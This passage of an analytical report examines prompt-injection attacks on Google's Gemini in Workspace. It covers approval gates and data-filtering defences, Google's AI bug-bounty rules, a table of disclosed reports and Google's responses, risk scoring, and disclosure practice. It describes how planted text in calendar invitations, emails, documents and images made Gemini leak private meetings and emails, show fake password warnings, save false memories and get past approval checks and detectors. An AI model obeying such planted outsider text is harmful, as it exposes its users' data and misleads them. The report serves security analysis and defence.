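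The gate rarely interrupted the agent in testing. Across 123 ordinary tasks, it held eight of the agent's 899 tool calls for approval and blocked one. But the special rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, and the researchers expect that more sensitive resources or more rules could cause more interruptions.

Yu and colleagues restrict the data their agent receives rather than the actions it can take. Before the agent uses a tool, a model specifies what information the agent needs and in what format. After the tool runs, the model extracts only that information from the result. If the agent needs a colleague's email address, it gets the address without the notes stored beside it, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. With a second check added, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on average across three models, none of them Gemini.

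Those were fixed attacks, so the result needs the same caution as the early results for spotlighting. The method is also harder to apply to documents, because an agent summarising a contract needs the whole text, including anything an attacker has added. The second check therefore shows the text to a model and looks for any tool call it triggers. Like the Agent Platform's check, it could miss private text in an image's address, so an assistant would still need to block external images.

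A gate for Workspace could require approval for emails, file shares and new calendar events, as well as web pages, once Gemini had read text from an outsider. This would have interrupted Miggo's theft, but it would also interrupt a lot of normal work, because employees use Gemini to answer clients, book meetings with suppliers and deal with invoices, which all start with text from outsiders. People who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

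The application would have to show the approval request in a window it controls, with the real recipient and content. SafeBreach's method worked because Gemini wrote the permission request itself, and the attacker could influence the wording. Some functions would be lost, such as automatically answering customers' emails overnight, because each reply would have to wait until someone arrived in the morning to approve it.

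## When does Google treat a Gemini prompt injection as a security flaw?

Researchers who get Gemini to follow planted text usually report it to Google, which decides whether it is a security flaw. In the published cases, Google's decision has depended more on the consequences than on whether Gemini followed an outsider's instructions.

### What Google pays for

Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws, the AI VRP, on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, reported that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. Many of those reports had come under its Abuse VRP. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

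Under the new rules, Google doesn't pay just because Gemini followed an outsider's text, but it may pay if the text caused one of eight kinds of harm. This distinction could explain why descriptions of these rules also seem contradictory. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar lists prompt injections among the flaws the programme covers.

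The most serious flaws are prompt injections that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* calls these rogue actions. An invitation that made Gemini delete a meeting would change the victim's data, but Google could question whether losing one meeting had a clear security impact. Leaking sensitive information without the user's approval also counts, as in GeminiJack and Miggo's calendar theft. Google also rewards reports of lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which would presumably include false facts saved in Gemini's long-term memory.

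Google treats phishing through prompt injection as a security flaw only if the attack injects HTML that persists on a Google-branded site and affects other users without a warning that the content is user-generated. A Gemini reply that gives one user a fake support number wouldn't qualify.

Google treats most other bad output as a content problem and asks people to report it through the product's feedback feature. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this feedback records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Content problems are also hard to judge. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes Google's plan to fund research on jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates. Planted instructions raise the same difficulty, because a researcher can reword one successful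 text many times, and Google then has to decide whether the versions count as separate reports.

Rewards also depend on the product. The "flagship" tier includes the Gemini app and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. AI Studio and the coding agent Jules are in the "standard" tier, and most other AI features are in a third. When the programme opened, a report of an attack that changed a victim's account or data, for example by deleting files, could earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Data theft could earn up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for quality and novelty could raise the top reward to $30,000.

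Typical payments are probably much lower. At an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That averages roughly $5,700 per report. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* says the new AI VRP paid $350,000, about 2% of that year's total for all programmes.

Gemini Enterprise probably comes under separate rules. In March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered Google Cloud products that handle reasonably sensitive data, but Workspace reports went to another programme. GeminiJack involved both Workspace, which held the planted document and the stolen emails, and a Cloud product, which contained the flaw.

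On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate programme for open-source software, after a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid. It expects to give an update in early 2027 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause does not apply to Gemini, but the AI VRP could face the same problem because AI models can reword a planted instruction with very little effort.

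### Which reports led to changes

The published verdicts span the old rules and the new ones:

| Report | What the researchers showed | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Yeung, 2024 | False warnings and altered summaries in Gmail, Slides and Drive | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" |
| Nassi and colleagues, February 2025 | Theft of meeting titles and an email subject; control of windows and lights | New confirmations, link checks and a classifier |
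| Tenable, April 2025 | Theft of saved information and location through the browsing tool | A fix in June 2025 |
| Noma, May or June 2025 | Theft of emails through an image | A repair by November 2025 |
| SafeBreach, August 2025 | Control of windows, a false memory and a video call | A better classifier by November 2025 |
| FireTail, September 2025 | False meeting details in Gemini's answer | No action |
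| Checkmarx, October 2025 | A link that could carry data, with no demonstration on Gemini | "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" |
| Miggo, published in January 2026 | Private meetings copied into a new event | A change that Google hasn't described |

Whether a report demonstrated data loss explains most of this pattern. Google made changes after all four reports that showed private data reaching a place where an outsider or colleague could read it. It declined to act on three reports that didn't show this. SafeBreach's report is the exception. Google strengthened its defences even though the demonstrations sent no files or emails to an outsider.

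A slightly different rule fits all eight cases. Google acted when planted text had an effect beyond Gemini's reply, such as sending data out, saving a memory or opening a window, but not when only the reply changed. The effects it acted on closely match the harms the AI VRP rewards most.

But eight cases are too few to establish the rule, and the reports differed in other ways. Nassi and colleagues submitted 14 scenarios together, including insults and spam, so we can't tell how Google would have judged those two alone. They also contacted several Google employees directly and asked them to escalate the findings. A researcher without such contacts might have waited longer for an answer.

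The rules also changed between reports. FireTail reported its findings 18 days before the AI VRP opened. When Martin and Yeung reported their attack on Slides, Google told them it already knew about the issue and considered it intended behaviour. Google had ruled out rewards for known issues (Google, 2023), so it could have refused to pay without judging the harm.

Google's treatment of invisible tag characters is harder to fit to a consistent rule. It accepted an earlier report about them as a valid bug but declined FireTail's. Google may have considered them less serious in Calendar, or a different reviewer may have handled FireTail's report.

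Google may refuse a report as "Intended Behavior", which means that Gemini worked as designed and needs no repair. A refusal marked "Infeasible" suggests that Google saw a reason to change something but didn't think the change was practical. The second matters more to a company deciding whether to connect its inbox, because it may leave a weakness in place.

### Is a misleading answer a security flaw?

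The disagreement is clearest in a test that Martin and Yeung ran on Gmail. White text in an email made Gemini tell the user that their password had been compromised and direct them to a lookalike Google web address to change it. Google classified this report as "intended behaviour".

Google can defend that decision by arguing that the attack crossed no access boundary. The sender could already email the user and could have written the same lie in visible text. Gemini didn't show the user anything they weren't allowed to see, and it sent nothing to the sender. Any theft would happen later, on a website outside Google's control, and only if the user entered their password there.

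The 2023 criteria offer some support for this view, since Google excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, and fake password warnings are much older than Gemini. But Google's examples concern people who use an AI product to do harm themselves, such as searching for flaws in software, so the exclusion fits less well when an outsider takes over someone else's assistant.

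Researchers reply that a warning from Gemini is more convincing than the same warning from a stranger. Nassi and colleagues argue that people implicitly trust Google's assistant in a way they don't trust text messages and emails, so they may follow a link it gives them. This is plausible, especially when the user has just asked Gemini for help, but neither paper measured how many people would believe a warning from Gemini and ignore the same warning in an email. If few would, Google's comparison with ordinary phishing would be fair.

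They also argue that the same weakness becomes theft once an exit channel exists. In 2024, Martin and Yeung had already met every condition but the last with a shared document. Delayed triggering is an even better example, because Rehberger's first tests of it sent nothing to an outsider, but the invitation study later used it to steal meeting titles. A verdict based on today's exit channels can therefore become outdated when Gemini gets a new tool.

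Google could answer that it works on the underlying weakness whether or not it accepts a particular report. Its classifiers and model training target planted instructions, including those that only produce a false summary. Blocking a route that data could leave by is also more reliable than anticipating every wording an attacker might use. These are good reasons to pay more for reports that demonstrate a complete theft.

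These reasons are weaker grounds for closing a report altogether. A security report can give the researcher a named contact, an answer and an agreed publication date, while a comment sent through a feedback button may produce none of these. If a stranger's file can make Gemini ignore its user, an attacker needs only a way to send data out to commit theft. Google could keep such a report open without paying the full reward for data theft.

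Other AI companies also seem slow to recognize AI vulnerabilities. Piao (2025) studied these companies' reward and disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and suggests that the policies may lag behind academic research and real incidents.

### How the calendar study scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues disputed the industry's view that attacks like theirs pose little risk. They adapted a security standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434, which combines an attack's impact with its likelihood.

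They rated impact on a scale from negligible to critical in four areas: money, daily activities, safety and privacy. The highest of the four ratings became the overall impact. Stealing someone's meetings was severe because of the loss of privacy, and stealing their emails was critical, even though neither cost the victim any money. Likelihood was the average of the six factors described earlier. A grid then combined the two. These are the parts of it that matter most here:

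| Likelihood score | Minor impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to below 2.4) | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to below 1.8) | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats carried a high to critical risk. In its list of 14 threats, 10 have those ratings (four critical, two very high and four high), which is 71%. Three of the 14 (phishing, the email worm and disinformation) were not new demonstrations. Without them, the share is 8 out of 11, which happens to be 73%.

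Small changes in likelihood would have little effect on the result. Nearly every threat scored 2.5 for likelihood, so the differences in risk come almost entirely from impact. If every threat fell to "likely", the same ten would still rate high or above, because the grid rates a moderate impact as high in both rows. If they all fell to "moderately likely", six would remain, or 43%. A threat with a score of 2.5 would have to lose at least five of the 15 points behind its average to fall that far.

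The bigger problem is that none of the likelihood score's six factors measures how often Gemini acts on the planted text, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts scores the same as one that always works. The score also doesn't directly measure whether an invitation reaches the calendar, even though, according to the paper, this depends on the user's settings.

Averaging can also hide an obstacle. A theft fails if any of its four conditions is impossible, but high scores on the other conditions can offset a zero in the average. The paper gives phishing a zero for user interaction, because the victim has to hand over their details, yet still rates it "likely".

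The impact scores can also exceed what the demonstrations showed. The email theft was rated critical, but the test took only one subject line. If the impact were rated severe, as it was for the meeting titles, the risk would fall from critical to very high. A planted document's likelihood is rated only "likely", but the risk would still be very high if the document led Gemini to leak emails.

### The lower ratings with defences

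The paper then estimated how five kinds of defence would change the risk. One of them, A/B testing, compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. For example, if a user only asked for their meetings, the assistant would try to open a web page only in the version that included the attacker's invitation.

Nassi and colleagues assumed that getting past a suitable combination of the defences would take advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The attacker would still have unlimited opportunities and could rely on an everyday question. The new likelihood is:

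(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17

This is just below 1.2, the upper limit of "unlikely", so all 14 threats fall to medium or lower. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return six threats to high, including the thefts of emails and meetings. The lower ratings depend heavily on the assumption that attackers would need scarce equipment and inside knowledge.

Later attacks give some reason to doubt that assumption. SafeBreach got past Google's repaired approval check by making Gemini ask two questions at once, and Miggo got past its detector with ordinary requests. Neither attack requires a cluster of processors. They don't disprove the estimate, because Google's defences weren't exactly the five that the paper scored, but they make it look optimistic for the defences Google had deployed.

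### What customers lose without a CVE

When a company repairs a flaw, it can record it as a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of flaws. When customers run the software on their own computers, the entry helps their staff find out which versions to replace. Google repairs Gemini on its own servers, so customers usually have nothing to install, and a CVE can seem unnecessary.

Cloud companies sometimes issue CVEs for flaws that customers don't have to patch, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In November 2024, Google Cloud announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its services even when customers didn't need to take any action.

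The public record for the Gemini cases is uneven. News reports use Noma's nickname, GeminiJack, rather than a CVE number, and Google Cloud's release notes for the period don't mention the repair. Google may have rated the flaw below critical, but it hasn't explained this publicly. Tenable published its own advisories, with the dates of its reports and Google's fixes. The invitation study includes a fuller account from Google of its changes, but no CVE number. Miggo's published account doesn't describe the repair. SafeBreach's findings stayed private for more than six months after Google confirmed its improvements. Google declined to fix the problems that HiddenLayer, FireTail and Checkmarx reported, so it had no repairs to announce.

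Without an official notice, customers may not know to look for past thefts. A company that used Agentspace in the summer of 2025 had no public warning about GeminiJack until Noma published its findings on 8 December. By then, any planted document might have been gone, and the company might have had few useful records because Google Cloud hadn't yet added its logs of questions and replies. The company would still have had to decide whether to tell clients or a regulator about a possible breach.

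An official notice would also have settled the basic facts that journalists disagreed about. Google could have listed the affected products, the dates of exposure and the relevant settings in one paragraph. Customers could then have confirmed that they were unaffected, or started an investigation, without comparing news reports.

CVEs also help companies compare suppliers over time, but a supplier that repairs flaws quietly may have fewer CVEs and so look safer than one that publishes every repair.

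A CVE suits a specific bug better than a model's general tendency to follow planted text, and a classifier that Google keeps retraining may have no version number that is meaningful to customers. But GeminiJack included a specific bug that let the assistant's reply make a browser load an outsider's image. Google could have described that bug and its fix without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

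### Have criminals used these attacks?

The published accounts of these attacks on Gemini identify no victims of criminals. Google denied that malicious hackers had exploited the flaws in the invitation study, but it said only that it had seen no evidence of real use of Figueroa's hidden email text. The second statement is weaker, because an attack could have happened without Google seeing evidence of it.

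Google is better able to check than anyone else because it can search the emails, invitations and documents on its servers for suspicious text, and it may have records of what Gemini did next. Neither statement covers what Google searched or how far back its records went.

Independent monitors have much less information. The OECD's entry on GeminiJack, for example, drew on news articles about Noma's research. A database that depends on news coverage can't include a theft that nobody noticed. Nassi and colleagues list the small number of known attacks as one reason people in the industry have considered the risk low.

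How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely a real theft would be to become public. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% belief that criminals used a particular attack, and thinks that any such use would have a 10% chance of coming to light. If no reports appear, the revised probability is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The lack of reports has barely changed the investigator's estimate. If real use had a 90% chance of being reported, the same lack of reports would reduce the probability of real use to 9%. The starting probability and both detection rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a lack of reports is weak evidence that an attack hasn't been used when it leaves few traces.

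GeminiJack, which stole data through images, left little that an employee would notice, whereas Miggo's attack left a new event on the victim's calendar. A lack of complaints is therefore somewhat better evidence against widespread theft through calendar events than against widespread theft through images.

Criminals may also have had little reason to use this attack, because ordinary phishing still works and an attacker who plants a document has to wait for someone to ask Gemini the right question. The attack becomes more attractive as Gemini reads more sources automatically and can do more with what it finds.

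Workspace already notifies users when Gemini blocks suspicious content. Google could publish how often this happens in Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and how many of the blocked items contained instructions to send data out, without revealing anyone's files. The figures would include security researchers' tests and omit successful thefts, but they would be better evidence of whether outsiders are trying to steal data this way.
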